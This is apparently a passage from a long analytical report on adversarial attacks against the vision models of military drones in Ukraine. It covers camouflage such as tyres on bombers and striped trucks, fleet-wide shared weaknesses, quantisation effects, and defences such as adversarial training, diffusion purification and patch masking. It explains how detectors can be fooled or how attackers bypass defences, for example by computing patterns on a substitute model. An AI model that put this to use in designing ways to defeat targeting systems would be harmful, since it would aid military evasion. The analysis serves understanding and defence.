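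Ukraine's clearest example of updating a deployed model is Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of weapon appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, CSIS reports. It then retrains the model and upgrades all the stations remotely. Because the stations stay in one place and have a connection, they avoid most of the delays that affect drones.

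| System | Reported time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy mine-hunting vehicles before AMMO | 12 months to retrain, 6 months to deploy | Domino |
| US Navy mine-hunting vehicles with AMMO | 6 days to retrain, 6 days to deploy | Domino |
| Vessels in a US Navy demonstration | Hours to deliver a retrained model | Striveworks |
| Zvook acoustic stations | About a week to collect data, then retraining and a remote upgrade | CSIS |
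| Ukrainian drones with target recognition | Frequent retraining, no interval given | CSIS |

CSIS reports that engineers retrain Ukrainian drones' models frequently to keep up with decoys and camouflage, but it gives no interval. The engineers prefer small models trained on small datasets, partly because these are quicker to update. A spokesman for Brave1 said that Ukraine was adapting continuously to Russian camouflage but gave no details. Without knowing the time between updates, outsiders cannot calculate how many sorties fly with an outdated model.

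The opponent can also change the pattern again. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Humphreys says retraining a classifier would take thousands of images of painted vehicles, "after which the paint scheme could be changed and the cycle starts again". If a new pattern appeared every ten days and each fix took six, the drones would be vulnerable 60 per cent of the time. With a 16-day fix, each correction would arrive after the pattern had changed. This assumes that every new pattern works and that training on the old ones doesn't help, which is the worst case for the drone's developer. A model trained on many paint schemes may rely less on paint.

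### One model for a whole fleet

Drones that run the same vision model make the same mistakes, so a crew that finds a pattern that fools one drone can use it against all of them. A laboratory that takes one drone apart also learns about the model the others use.

A fleet of drones with different airframes, made by different companies, may still steer with identical software. The Fourth Law sells a module with a camera, a small computer and guidance software for $50 to $100, and CSIS reports that dozens of drone manufacturers have integrated it. The module follows a target that the pilot has chosen, so these drones mainly share a tracker. The company was also testing automatic target recognition for cheap hardware, which could spread the same way.

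Suppose that any one pattern has a 20 per cent chance of fooling a given model, and the opponent tries ten patterns. If the whole fleet runs one model, the chance that at least one pattern works against every drone is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If the fleet is divided among four models with unrelated weaknesses, a pattern has a 0.16 per cent chance (0.2⁴) of fooling all four. The chance that at least one of the ten patterns does so is about 1.6 per cent. The opponent can still find patterns that fool one or two models, but each protects a truck from only part of the fleet.

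Real models share weaknesses, so using different detectors across a fleet helps less than it would if their weaknesses were independent. The transfer tests by Huang and colleagues suggest that the designs must differ substantially for a fleet to benefit much. The developer then has to retrain, test and distribute a fix for each detector, instead of one fix for a uniform fleet.

A shared weakness can last for years, as an example from radio shows. The US company Skydio sent Ukraine its X2 drone, which used fixed frequencies and struggled against Russian jamming. The company told CSIS that its staff made more than 30 visits between 2022 and 2024 to develop the jam-resistant X10D. Developing new software for a vision model should take much less time than developing a new drone, as long as the existing hardware can run it.

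Slow updates also help a crew that learns by trial and error. Comparing two paint schemes may take a month, as the earlier calculation suggested, and the crew gets consistent results if the drones' model stays the same throughout. If the developer replaces the model every six days, the crew is averaging results over five different models, and the scheme that did best may already be useless. Old drones left in storage can undo part of the benefit of frequent updates, because their outdated models are still vulnerable to old patterns.

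### What small computers leave room for

A drone without a link has to run everything on its own hardware, so developers compress the model. One method, quantisation, rounds each of the model's weights to the nearest value that fits in fewer bits. If the weights range from −1 to 1, eight bits allow 256 evenly spaced values, and rounding changes a weight by at most 0.004. Four bits allow only 16 values, so rounding can change a weight by up to 0.067.

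These small errors accumulate and shift the final score. Suppose they lower it by 0.1 and the detection threshold is 0.5. A plain truck with a score of 0.9 drops to 0.8, and the drone still detects it. A muddy or painted truck with a score of 0.55 drops to 0.45, and the drone misses it. An accuracy test on clear pictures would show little difference, because most of its scores are far above the threshold.

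*Recti-Q* (2026) found this kind of hidden loss in models quantised after training, a method that avoids retraining the whole model. The compressed models remained accurate on ordinary pictures but lost a disproportionate amount of accuracy on pictures unlike their training data. The tests used ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and similar faults, and PACS, which mixes photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches. The study's correction method recovered a substantial part of the loss while keeping the memory savings of 4-bit weights.

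The study tested image classifiers and didn't involve an attacker, but it may still be a better guide to painted trucks than many laboratory attacks, because Humphreys also explains the stripes as a way to make a truck look unlike the training data. Pruning, which deletes a model's less important connections, raises a similar concern. A developer who uses ordinary pictures to decide which connections matter may delete some that help only with unusual pictures.

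Quantisation can also hinder an attacker. Programs that compute adversarial patterns follow small changes in the model's score. Rounding turns smooth changes into steps, and a flat step gives no direction for adjusting the pattern. This makes a quantised model look robust in a simple test, but the attacker can compute the pattern on a full-precision copy and hope it also works on the quantised one. Rounding inside the model may also erase a very faint digital pattern, like the one in TNO's tests.

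The effect of paint is much harder for quantisation to round away, because paint can change a pixel from nearly black to nearly white. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) proposes a defence against patches for quantised networks, which suggests that quantisation alone does not stop them.

Low resolution can help the drone when the pattern has fine detail, as in RAND's outdoor trial, but broad patterns are less affected. With the example camera used earlier and a frame shrunk to 640 pixels, each pixel covers about 30 centimetres at 1,000 metres. A stripe half a metre wide spans 1.7 pixels at that distance and 3.3 at 500 metres. The smaller frame would blur most of a computed patch but leave such stripes partly visible.

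Compression and low resolution also save processing time that a defence could use. Scaleout's aircraft had 33 milliseconds between frames and took about 30 to process each one, which leaves only 3 milliseconds if the computer handles one frame at a time. Running a second detector of the same size on every frame would cut the rate from 30 frames a second to about 17. Running it on every tenth frame would add an average of 3 milliseconds per frame, which would just fit and give three checks a second, although the frame after each check would be late.

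A more efficient model would leave more time for checks. If compression made Scaleout's processing four times faster, for example, each frame would take 7.5 milliseconds, and the computer could run a second detector of the same size on every frame. Compression may therefore improve the system even if it weakens the detector, provided the developer uses the saved time for a good check.

Some aircraft can spare the extra electricity. If the motor draws 150 watts and the computer 10, doubling the computer's power use shortens the flight by about 6 per cent. Heat may be the bigger difficulty. Some processors need active cooling, which adds weight and complexity, according to *Embedded AI in Military Drones Is Redefining Autonomy and Operations*, an article by the event organiser IDGA. Every extra part on a cheap one-way drone also has to be worth adding for a single flight.

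### What disconnection takes away from the attacker

A drone without a receiver can't accept a false command or a malicious update in flight. It sends no video to an operator, so nobody can alter the video on the way. An attacker can change its software only by reaching the drone before launch or compromising the developer.

Cutting the link also deprives an opponent of feedback. CSIS reports that many small drones still send analogue video because it is cheap and reliable. An opponent who receives an unencrypted feed may see which vehicles the software marks and which it overlooks, and could use that to judge which paint schemes work against it. A drone that transmits nothing shows only which vehicle it attacks. To query its model repeatedly, the opponent then needs a captured drone or a copy of the model.

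The strongest argument for onboard autonomy is that jamming is common and computed patterns are, so far, mostly a laboratory threat. CSIS interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers and reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80. Taking the middle of each range, the share of autonomous attacks that a pattern would have to defeat before manual control became the better choice is

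1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.75 = 80%

Compared with highly skilled pilots, who succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time, the figure is about 47 per cent. The interviews were not a controlled test, and a "success" often means a hit within a reasonable distance of the chosen point. The figures also concern drones whose operator had already picked the target, so they are much stronger evidence for automatic steering than for automatic target selection. The Institute for the Study of War wrote in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify targets and generally needed some communication.

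An operator can often approve a target before the drone loses its link. Russian crews protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS, while the Ukrainian ZIR guidance system locks on from a kilometre away. At that distance the operator can check the target on video before the drone flies through the jammed area on its own, so a pattern that fools only the detector is of little use.

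Long-range jammers can cut the link before the operator has chosen a target. The drone must then either turn back or continue using its own detector. An opponent who has both a jammer and a pattern that fools the detector would prefer that it continue. If the drone always turns back, the pattern cannot deceive it, but the opponent can stop the attack with the jammer alone.

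## Evidence from the battlefield

Russia has laid tyres on its bombers and painted outlines of aircraft on its airfields and stripes on its supply trucks. Observers have described all three as attempts to deceive machine vision. That description combines four separate claims: that somebody saw the pattern, that its makers intended it to deceive machines, that it changed a model's output, and that it changed the result of an attack.

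A photograph is enough to prove that a pattern was sighted. Proving its purpose requires an order, a statement by the people who applied it, or strong circumstantial evidence such as timing. Showing that it affects a model requires running the model on the same object with and without the pattern. An effect on attacks is the hardest to establish because researchers must compare attacks on patterned and plain targets by weapons that relied on a model. A pattern may lower the model's score for a truck without protecting the truck, because the score can stay above the drone's threshold.

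| Case | Seen | Meant for machines | Changed a model's output | Changed the result of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on bombers, from 2023 | Yes | Probable, from the timing | Disputed, with no published measurements | Unknown; drones hit aircraft with tyres in 2025 |
| Painted outlines of aircraft and a submarine | Yes | Plausible | No known test | No known case |
| Repainted warships, 2023 | Yes | Probable, from the timing | No known test | No known case |
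| Striped trucks, 2026 | Yes | Probable, from the timing and Russian bloggers | Experts expect some effect; no known test | No known case |

### Tyres on the bombers

In late August 2023, satellite images showed coverings on bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 480 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Sharper images showed that the coverings were tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* reported at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres on their fuselages and, on some of the Tu-95s, along the wings. The practice continued into October 2024, when DroneXL (2024) reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, an Arctic base.

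The evidence that the tyres laid on bombers at Engels-2 were meant to confuse image-matching missiles is mostly their timing. On 23 August 2023, Ukraine struck a Russian air defence system in Crimea with a Neptune anti-ship missile modified to hit targets on land. A Ukrainian official told The War Zone that the missile flies to a set location by satellite navigation, then uses an infrared camera to search for a target that matches a stored image. Missiles of this kind generally abort the attack if they find no match, so breaking up a bomber's heat outline might save it. Cruder Ukrainian drones had attacked Engels-2 repeatedly before then, but nobody had laid out tyres in response.

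This makes the explanation probable, but the Neptune's range was only about 400 kilometres, so it could not have reached Engels-2 without modification. Some observers thought the tyres might offer physical protection. Even if the tyres were meant to confuse the Neptune's seeker, it compares the scene with a stored picture and does not necessarily use a trained object detector like the one on a modern attack drone.

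The only published detector result for the bombers comes from Preligens (2023), a French company that sells software for analysing satellite images. It announced that its AI detected the tyre-covered Tu-95s at Engels "without difficulty", but it had a product to promote and gave no scores or error rates. Still, it is unsurprising that a detector could find the bombers in satellite images. At 50 centimetres per pixel, a Tu-95's wingspan of about 50 metres spans 100 pixels, while a tyre one metre across spans two. Twenty such tyres would cover only about a tenth of a wing.

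### What Schuyler Moore said

The best-known statement about the tyres comes from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. At a public discussion on 13 September 2024, she said that if someone puts tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models" have difficulty recognising it. She called this a "classic unclassified example" but did not mention Russia or any specific model or test, according to the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024).

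Her remark is still some evidence of an effect on models, because she oversaw trials of such software and presumably knew of results she could not discuss. It doesn't contradict Preligens, since one model can succeed where many others fail. But it doesn't show how often the models failed, or whether they resembled any used on Ukraine's drones.

Moore cited the tyres as a reason for giving soldiers tools to retrain models themselves. If an update took six months, she said, the opponent could swap the tyres for something else the next day. DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters* describes the programme she was promoting, which aimed to let users build a working model within seven days.

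The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treated Moore's remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose. But in the earlier interview with DefenseScoop, her colleague Michael Foster, Centcom's chief data officer, pointed to an image "in the media" and said that the Russians were "presumably" trying to defeat AI. He seems to have inferred this from the same pictures everyone else had seen. Moore agreed that it was the best example and added no intelligence of her own. A later article, Oleniak's *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires*, attributes to Moore an account of what the Russians believed that does not appear in her remark.

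### Covered aircraft under attack

On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spider's Web, Ukraine's security service launched small drones from cargo trucks deep inside Russia and attacked four air bases. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* puts the number of aircraft struck at more than 40. Tochnyi, a group that analyses open sources, confirmed the loss of eleven bombers from satellite imagery: seven Tu-95s and four Tu-22M3s.

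The Insider describes footage of drones hitting aircraft that had little protection beyond the tyres on their fuselages. *Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers avoided decoy aircraft* (Views From Above) concludes that neither the tyres nor the simple decoys at several of the bases misled the drones.

Hits on bombers with tyres on them count as evidence against the tyres as an attack on machine vision only if a model was aiming the drones, since a pilot watching live video can recognise a bomber despite the tyres. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) relays reports that Ukraine used AI to direct the drones at weak spots on the aircraft and trained it on old Russian planes in museums. The museum planes presumably had no tyres laid on them, so hits by such a model would be good evidence that the tyres did not stop it. Chatham House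 cautions that the full details are not known, and the public accounts do not show which drones, if any, a model steered in their final seconds.

### Painted aircraft, a submarine and warships

At Engels, Russia also painted two outlines of Tu-95MS bombers on parking stands, next to a real bomber with tyres on it. Militarnyi's *Russians draw Tu-95MS strategic bombers at Engels air base* reported them from satellite images. The War Zone also describes a submarine silhouette at a naval base, with a false sail (the tower on top of the hull). Such outlines are decoys because they give a weapon a false target.

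The outlines could be meant to fool an image-matching missile or a person who plans strikes from satellite pictures, so their purpose is less certain than that of the tyres. Their value against a missile would depend on its angle of approach, because a flat outline has the right shape from directly above but lacks the tail, about 12 metres high, that a real Tu-95 shows from the side. An infrared seeker would detect the outline only if the paint differed from the concrete in temperature or in how well it radiates heat. Neither article reports a missile crater in an empty painted stand, which would be clear evidence that the outlines had worked.

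Russia repainted some ships of its Black Sea Fleet in 2023, around the time Ukraine began to use the Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile that also matches infrared images. According to The War Zone, crews blacked out large parts of the ships with paint designed to suppress infrared, probably to break up the silhouette. This explanation is fairly convincing because the paint targets the kind of sensor the missile uses. The article reports no results from attacks on repainted ships.

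### The striped trucks

The first reports of striped trucks date from late May 2026. Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* cites a 30 May report by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express about a KamAZ truck painted black and white. A Russian military blogger's channel carried another picture on 31 May. On the same day, the Russian news site www1.ru claimed in *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) that the paint was meant to counter the Hornet's optics.

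By 1 June, there were enough pictures to distinguish two patterns on KamAZ and Ural trucks, roughly straight zebra stripes and swirling, leaf-like shapes (Newdick, 2026, *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*). Both cover most of the outside of the truck, including the wheels and tyres. Newdick could not tell whether the crews had painted white over black, over the standard dark green, or over a mixture of the two.

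The trucks had become much more dangerous to drive. Ukraine was attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, on roads that RFE/RL says civilian and military traffic share. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* ("A tactic from 100 years ago"), which draws on The Telegraph, reports that such mid-range strikes quadrupled between February and May. Tochnyi geolocated 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May.

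Given this timing, the crews probably had drones in mind, and Russian sources support that reading. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint from France 24, quotes one blogger on confusing enemy guidance systems and another who named the Hornet. The bloggers may know the crews or may be guessing from the pictures. These reports contain no order and no statement from a crew.

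### Why the paint may work

Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at the Military Academy of Belgium, told RFE/RL that a detector learns for itself which colours, textures and other features go with each label. Forest-green paint and the "Z" that Russian forces put on their vehicles would be obvious cues. Stripes hide the green paint and may obscure the "Z". He expects the stripes to affect the detector if its training data contain no such patterns.

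A simplified detector with three cues shows how this could happen. Suppose it adds up the evidence for a truck and converts the sum into a score:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−sum))

The sum starts at −2, because most things in a scene are not trucks. The outline adds 2, the green paint 1.5 and the wheels 1. A plain truck reaches 2.5, which gives a score of 0.92. If stripes remove the evidence from the paint and the wheels, the sum falls to 0 and the score to 0.50. If they also halve the evidence from the outline, the score drops to 0.27.

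Another detector might rely mainly on the outline, adding 4 for it and 0.25 each for the paint and wheels. It also gives a plain truck 0.92, but if the stripes leave the outline intact, the score only falls to 0.88. Both models would do equally well in a test on ordinary trucks. Real detectors combine thousands of cues, but the dispute over the stripes also depends on which cues Ukraine's models learned to rely on, which Ukraine has not published.

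Todd Humphreys, the University of Texas at Austin engineer who called the striped trucks "out of distribution", suspects that the vision models rely on fragile cues. In *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), his Radionavigation Laboratory describes the problem as brittleness. A model often depends on very specific features, and the paint replaces them with unexpected ones.

De Cubber also argues that military developers have to define targets narrowly, because a model trained on military buses should not treat school buses as targets. On a road with civilian lorries, a cautious developer would want the model to require military cues such as green paint. This makes the model easier to defeat, because an opponent can remove those cues or paint over them.

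The comparison with naval "dazzle" camouflage is less helpful. The artist Norman Wilkinson devised it in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and heading, which they needed to aim a torpedo. According to Khomenko's summary, Defense Express objects that AI target recognition does not depend on those measurements. This is a fair objection to the analogy, but Humphreys's argument doesn't depend on the analogy, because he claims only that the trucks look unlike the training pictures.

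### Thermal cameras and human eyes

Critics of the paint often point to thermal cameras. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that the stripes would offer very little protection against a drone that mainly detects heat. Defense Express believes paint does not affect thermal sensors at all.

That is too strong for a sunny day, because dark and white paint absorb different amounts of sunlight. As a rough guide,

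degrees above air temperature = share of sunlight absorbed × sunlight ÷ heat lost per degree

If a painted surface receives 800 watts of sunlight per square metre and loses 20 watts per square metre for each degree it is hotter than the air, dark paint that absorbs 90 per cent of the sunlight will settle at 36 degrees hotter than the air, and white paint that absorbs 25 per cent at 10 degrees hotter. The stripes on a parked truck could therefore show up on a thermal camera. Airflow would shrink the difference on a moving truck, and at night it would mostly disappear, though the engine and exhaust would remain hot.

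The objection also depends on which cameras the drone carries. Shumlianskyi's list of the Hornet's parts, described earlier, includes two daytime cameras but no thermal camera. If the Hornets that hunt trucks also lack a thermal camera, the critics' main argument does not apply to the drone that the paint was reportedly meant to counter. Nick Reynolds of the British defence institute RUSI is more cautious, saying in Modern Ghana that the result will depend on the sensors and algorithms, how the drone combines daylight and thermal images, and whether the paint itself reduces the truck's heat signature.

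A stronger objection is that a human operator may be watching the drone's video. Vesti.bg reports that the Hornet uses the Starlink satellite network to resist jamming, so an operator can often still see the video deep behind the front. Defense Express expects the paint to have little effect, except perhaps a psychological one, on an operator who already has the truck in view. In July 2026, Humphreys's own laboratory wrote that remote human operators still flew the battlefield drones.

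Newdick concludes that the paint is presumably meant for the search phase, before anyone has chosen a target. The paint could matter in that phase even with a person in charge, because an operator who oversees several drones relies on the software's markers.

### Conspicuous trucks and retraining

The stripes also make a truck easier to see. Suppose white paint reflects 80 per cent of the light and dark green 10 per cent, and each covers half the truck. The truck then reflects an average of 45 per cent, four and a half times as much as a plain green one. On a dark road, an operator may notice the brighter truck from too far away to make out the stripes.

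Newdick adds that Ukraine could train a drone to look for the pattern. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like it, so the stripes would mark a truck as Russian. Van Etten's laboratory work supports this idea, showing that a second detector can find patches more easily than the vehicles they hide. Marijan warns that a model trained too heavily on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a print on a building, which would be especially dangerous on roads shared by military and civilian vehicles.

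The public pictures show only a handful of trucks, far fewer than the thousands of images Humphreys thinks retraining would take. But developers may not need real images, because they can add stripes to existing truck pictures digitally or render striped trucks in a simulator. Newdick notes that developers can train such models quickly in a digital environment. By varying the stripes at random, they might prepare the model for patterns that no crew has painted yet. Newdick leaves open how hard it would be to cover endless new patterns.

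Brave1 told RFE/RL that Ukraine is continuously adapting, but had "no comment on the specifics". The reply confirms that Ukraine takes notice of Russian camouflage, but not whether the stripes ever caused a miss or led Ukraine to retrain a model.

One of the doubters, a Russian blogger who reported the new paint, thought it unlikely to have any effect on modern AI in attack drones, though he added that only combat experience would show whether it did. His opinion deserves some weight because it runs against his own side's interest, but he offered no test either.

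### Improvised paint

Based on the public evidence, the stripes are an improvised out-of-distribution attack, not a computed patch. The crews made the trucks look unusual and hoped the drones' models would fail.

The paint looks improvised. The two designs differ greatly, and they appear to have been painted in plain white over whatever was underneath. Computed patterns are usually intricate and colourful, and they work best when printed accurately. No Russian account in these reports mentions a detector, a computer or a test.

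Appearance alone can't show whether a striped pattern was optimised to fool a detector. Someone could run sketches of stripes through an open detector and give the crews the best one, and the result would still look hand-painted. Signs of such a process would include the same unusual layout on many trucks, or a document describing the process. An analyst could also compare the real pattern with random rearrangements of the same stripes. If the real pattern lowered a detector's scores much more than the rearrangements did, someone had probably optimised it.

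The distinction affects how the threat would develop, because improvised paint is cheap enough to be worth trying even if it rarely works. Suppose paint and labour cost $100 and a truck with its load is worth $50,000. The paint would pay for itself if it saved one truck in 500. Marijan sees the tactic as part of a war of attrition, in which each side gains small advantages and forces the other to work to adapt.

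### No measured effect so far

No known public test has compared a detector's scores on pictures of the striped trucks with its scores on pictures of plain ones. None of the reports includes a loss rate for painted vehicles. There is therefore strong evidence that the striped trucks were sighted and good evidence of the stripes' purpose, but only expert prediction that they affect a model.

The claim has nevertheless been stated more confidently as it spread. De Cubber said that an unfamiliar pattern would affect a detector's performance, and RFE/RL wrote that zebra patterns "may be able to" throw off some systems. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, states that experts "confirm" the patterns can do so, but cites no new test.

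There is also little evidence that Russia is improving its patterns. RFE/RL suggested that the swirling design might have evolved from the earlier stripes. But Newdick had pictures of both by 1 June, within days of the first report, so two crews may have had different ideas. The laboratory's July account still describes stripes. None of these reports mentions Ukrainian crews painting their own trucks in this way, although The War Zone judged in 2024 that Ukraine had used physical decoys more than Russia.

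Even a complete list of destroyed trucks might not show an effect. If 2 per cent of the trucks on the road had stripes and the paint did nothing, 130 strikes in a month would hit two or three striped trucks on average. If the paint halved the risk, they would hit one or two. Chance could easily produce either number, and the rapid growth of the campaign would make comparisons between months unreliable.

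The assessment by DARPA, the US military research agency, therefore still largely holds. DARPA's *SABER*, the 2025 description of the programme that Bastian presented, states that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Russia had been covering bombers with tyres for about two years by then. DARPA does not mention the tyres, so it is unclear whether it considered the evidence too weak or meant only computed attacks. The striped trucks came later, but they do not amount to a demonstration because their effect has not been measured.

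DARPA says the US military has only a limited ability to test its deployed AI systems for weaknesses to adversarial attacks, so the operational risks "remain largely unknown". This limited testing partly explains the shortage of demonstrated attacks. DARPA's SABER program is meant to fill the gap by attacking autonomous ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years.

### Secrecy and selective footage

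The public record of the war consists largely of what each side chose to release. Suppose drones attack 100 plain trucks and hit 70, and attack 100 striped trucks and hit 40. If the drone units publish videos of half of their hits and none of their misses, the public will see 35 hits on plain trucks and 20 on striped ones. Viewers can't calculate the success rates without knowing how many attacks took place.

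A pattern painted on a truck may fool a drone's detector without causing a failed attack. If the drone misses the truck during its search, it flies on and attacks something else. The truck appears in no record of attacks, including the drone unit's own, unless someone later reviews the whole flight. The paint could therefore protect trucks without changing the average success rate per attack.

Although an unusual amount of material was published about Spider's Web, Tochnyi could not assess what damage, if any, 76 of the small attack drones had caused, because the released video and satellite images did not show it. The images show which bombers burned, but not whether the tyres on an aircraft caused a drone to miss it.

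Both governments also have reasons to keep quiet, whether or not the stripes work. If they work, Ukraine would not want to encourage the crews, and Russia would not want to hasten a fix. If they fail, Ukraine might prefer the crews to keep painting their trucks in a pattern that operators can easily see.

Brave1's refusal to give details is therefore almost worthless as evidence. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the paint works or fails, and that Brave1 would refuse to comment 95 per cent of the time if it worked and 90 per cent if it failed. After the refusal, the probability that the paint works is

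0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The observer's initial estimate was 50 per cent. A leaked test report, a captured Russian instruction or full video from a drone that flew past a striped truck would change that estimate far more.

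## Onboard defences and testing before deployment

A developer can make a vision model harder to fool, check its output before the drone acts on it, or limit what the drone may do on that output alone. Many of the latest measurements for small onboard computers come from GuardAI, a three-year research project that the European Union funds until September 2027. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists drones, connected vehicles and network equipment among the project's subjects. GuardAI plans to use its drones to monitor civilian infrastructure, but their computing power is as limited as an attack drone's.

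### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data. For each image x, a program searches for the small change δ that raises the model's error most. The model then learns the correct answer y for the altered image:

minimise the average of [max L(f(x + δ), y)], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The defence changes only the model's weights, so the drone's computer does no extra work in flight. The extra computation happens during training. If the search takes ten steps, each image needs about eleven passes through the model instead of one.

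*D2.2*, a GuardAI progress report (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026), compares adversarial training with purification, which cleans each image before the model receives it. The tests used CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny pictures from RAND's experiment. The PGD attack takes many small steps and limits the change to any one pixel, while CW looks for the smallest overall change that causes an error. The table shows the share of pictures that the classifier labelled correctly and the delay on a Jetson Xavier NX, an older board from the same family as the one Scaleout flew.

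| Defence | Unaltered pictures | Under PGD | Under CW | Added time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | None |
| Adversarial training | 86.0% | 54.2% | 7.2% | None |
| Standard purification | 87.2% | 83.1% | 85.8% | 4.7 s |
| Faster purification | 89.8% | 82.4% | 88.2% | 0.22 s |
| Faster purification, smaller network | 80.6% | 63.6% | 75.7% | 0.14 s |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 8 percentage points. It helped considerably against projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack the developers had used in training, but very little against the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack. An attacker who knows which attack the developers trained against can choose a different one.

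Compressing a model may undo part of the benefit of adversarial training. Savva, Demirel and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)*, cite earlier experiments in which the training became much less effective once the model's weights were reduced from 32 bits to 8.

### Cleaning the image

The purifiers in the table use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. They add noise to the picture, which drowns out the attacker's faint pattern, and then remove the noise step by step. The standard method typically takes 1,000 steps, but GuardAI's version skips most of them and needs as few as 30. The project calls this version VisionGuard, but it is unrelated to the motion check of the same name in the FlyTrap study.

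Pikoulis and colleagues also tried VisionGuard on aerial photographs. Under PGD, it raised the classifier's accuracy from zero to 63.0 per cent. On unaltered photographs, accuracy fell from 87.1 to 70.9 per cent. If a is the share of images that an attacker has altered, the defence breaks even when

87.1 × (1 − a) = 70.9 × (1 − a) + 63.0 × a, so a ≈ 20%

If the attacker alters fewer than one image in five, purifying every image causes more mistakes than it prevents. It would be better to turn the purifier on only when there is other evidence of an attack.

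Speed is a bigger obstacle. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and on larger photographs of faces even the smaller network needed 3.1 seconds per picture on the Jetson. In that time Scaleout's aircraft would fly 63 metres, and a drone diving at 200 kilometres an hour would cover 175 metres. Pikoulis and colleagues consider the method viable for larger images on such hardware. That may be true for a survey drone that can tolerate the delay, but the method is too slow for a drone that steers by 30 frames a second.

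Another test on the face photographs assumed an attacker who knows about the purifier. This attacker has to calculate how each pixel affects the final answer, which the purifier makes difficult, so the attack uses a simple approximation in place of the purifier when calculating each change to the picture. VisionGuard kept 78.4 per cent accuracy, against 55.7 per cent for standard purification. Pikoulis and colleagues attribute the advantage to the way VisionGuard "effectively masks the gradient landscape", which means that the attacker could not tell which way to adjust the picture.

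That explanation weakens the result. As with quantised models, an attacker might still find a harmful pattern by computing it on a substitute.

GuardAI has developed a much lighter purifier for driving, called LightPure. It splits the image into coarse shapes and fine detail, then shrinks the detail values by a fixed amount, because faint attacks mostly alter the detail. If that amount is 0.05, a value of 0.03 becomes zero and one of 0.40 becomes 0.35. A small network then restores real edges that the shrinking weakened. LightPure adds less than 0.5 per cent to the size of the driving model and processes 17 frames a second.

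In the best case, LightPure improved the overlap between predicted and true drivable ground by 167 per cent over the attacked model. The percentage is relative, so an overlap of 30 per cent would rise to 80 per cent. The project still plans to test it against stronger white-box attacks.

The tests of all these purifiers used faint digital changes, not paint. A painted stripe shows up in the image as strongly as any real marking on the truck, so a filter strong enough to remove it would also remove the markings that the detector needs.

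### Finding and masking patches

GuardAI's work on patches began with a test of simple ones. Pikoulis and colleagues pasted plain, chequered and randomly coloured squares onto objects in VisDrone photographs and ran YOLOv5 on the altered images. Squares of 64 by 64 pixels reduced average precision from 0.993 to 0.178 with random colours and to 0.165 with plain grey. White and chequered squares of 32 by 32 pixels reduced it to 0.356 and 0.343, respectively.

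They conclude that an attacker may not need a sophisticated pattern, which agrees with Woo and Lee's results for random colours. But the median object in VisDrone spans only 34 pixels, so a 64-pixel square at full size would completely hide such an object from any detector, whatever the pattern. The near-perfect starting score also suggests unusually easy scenes, since Van Etten's detector reached an F1 score of only 0.55 on bare vehicles from the same collection.

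The project's defence, SaliSAM, looks for the patch and paints over it. A patch that fools a detector usually causes abnormally strong activity inside the network, so SaliSAM first marks the area with the strongest response. A second model, Segment Anything, divides the picture into regions with clean outlines. SaliSAM selects the regions that overlap the marked area and fills them in from their surroundings. SaliSAM needs no training on examples of patches.

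With one patch per image, SaliSAM restored the correct result in 86 per cent of successfully attacked photographs of people and 56 per cent of more varied photographs. In the varied set, it restored 37 per cent when several objects had patches. It spoiled the result for only 1.0 to 2.4 per cent of clean images. The best earlier method, Saluitl, did slightly better on photographs of people with two patches (84 against 82 per cent) and spoiled fewer clean images throughout, although Pikoulis and colleagues write that SaliSAM consistently beat it.

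SaliSAM runs its search on every image, attacked or not, and the results don't include its speed on a drone's computer or a test against an attacker who knows the method. Such an attacker could add a penalty for strong network activity when computing the patch, much as Xie and colleagues adapted FlyTrap to the checks they faced.

Filling in a patch also doesn't reveal what is beneath it. If the pattern covers the whole vehicle, as the Russian stripes do, a masking defence that works perfectly may replace the truck with realistic empty road. A drone searching for trucks would be more useful if it reported the suspicious area as a possible target.

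### Checking results against each other

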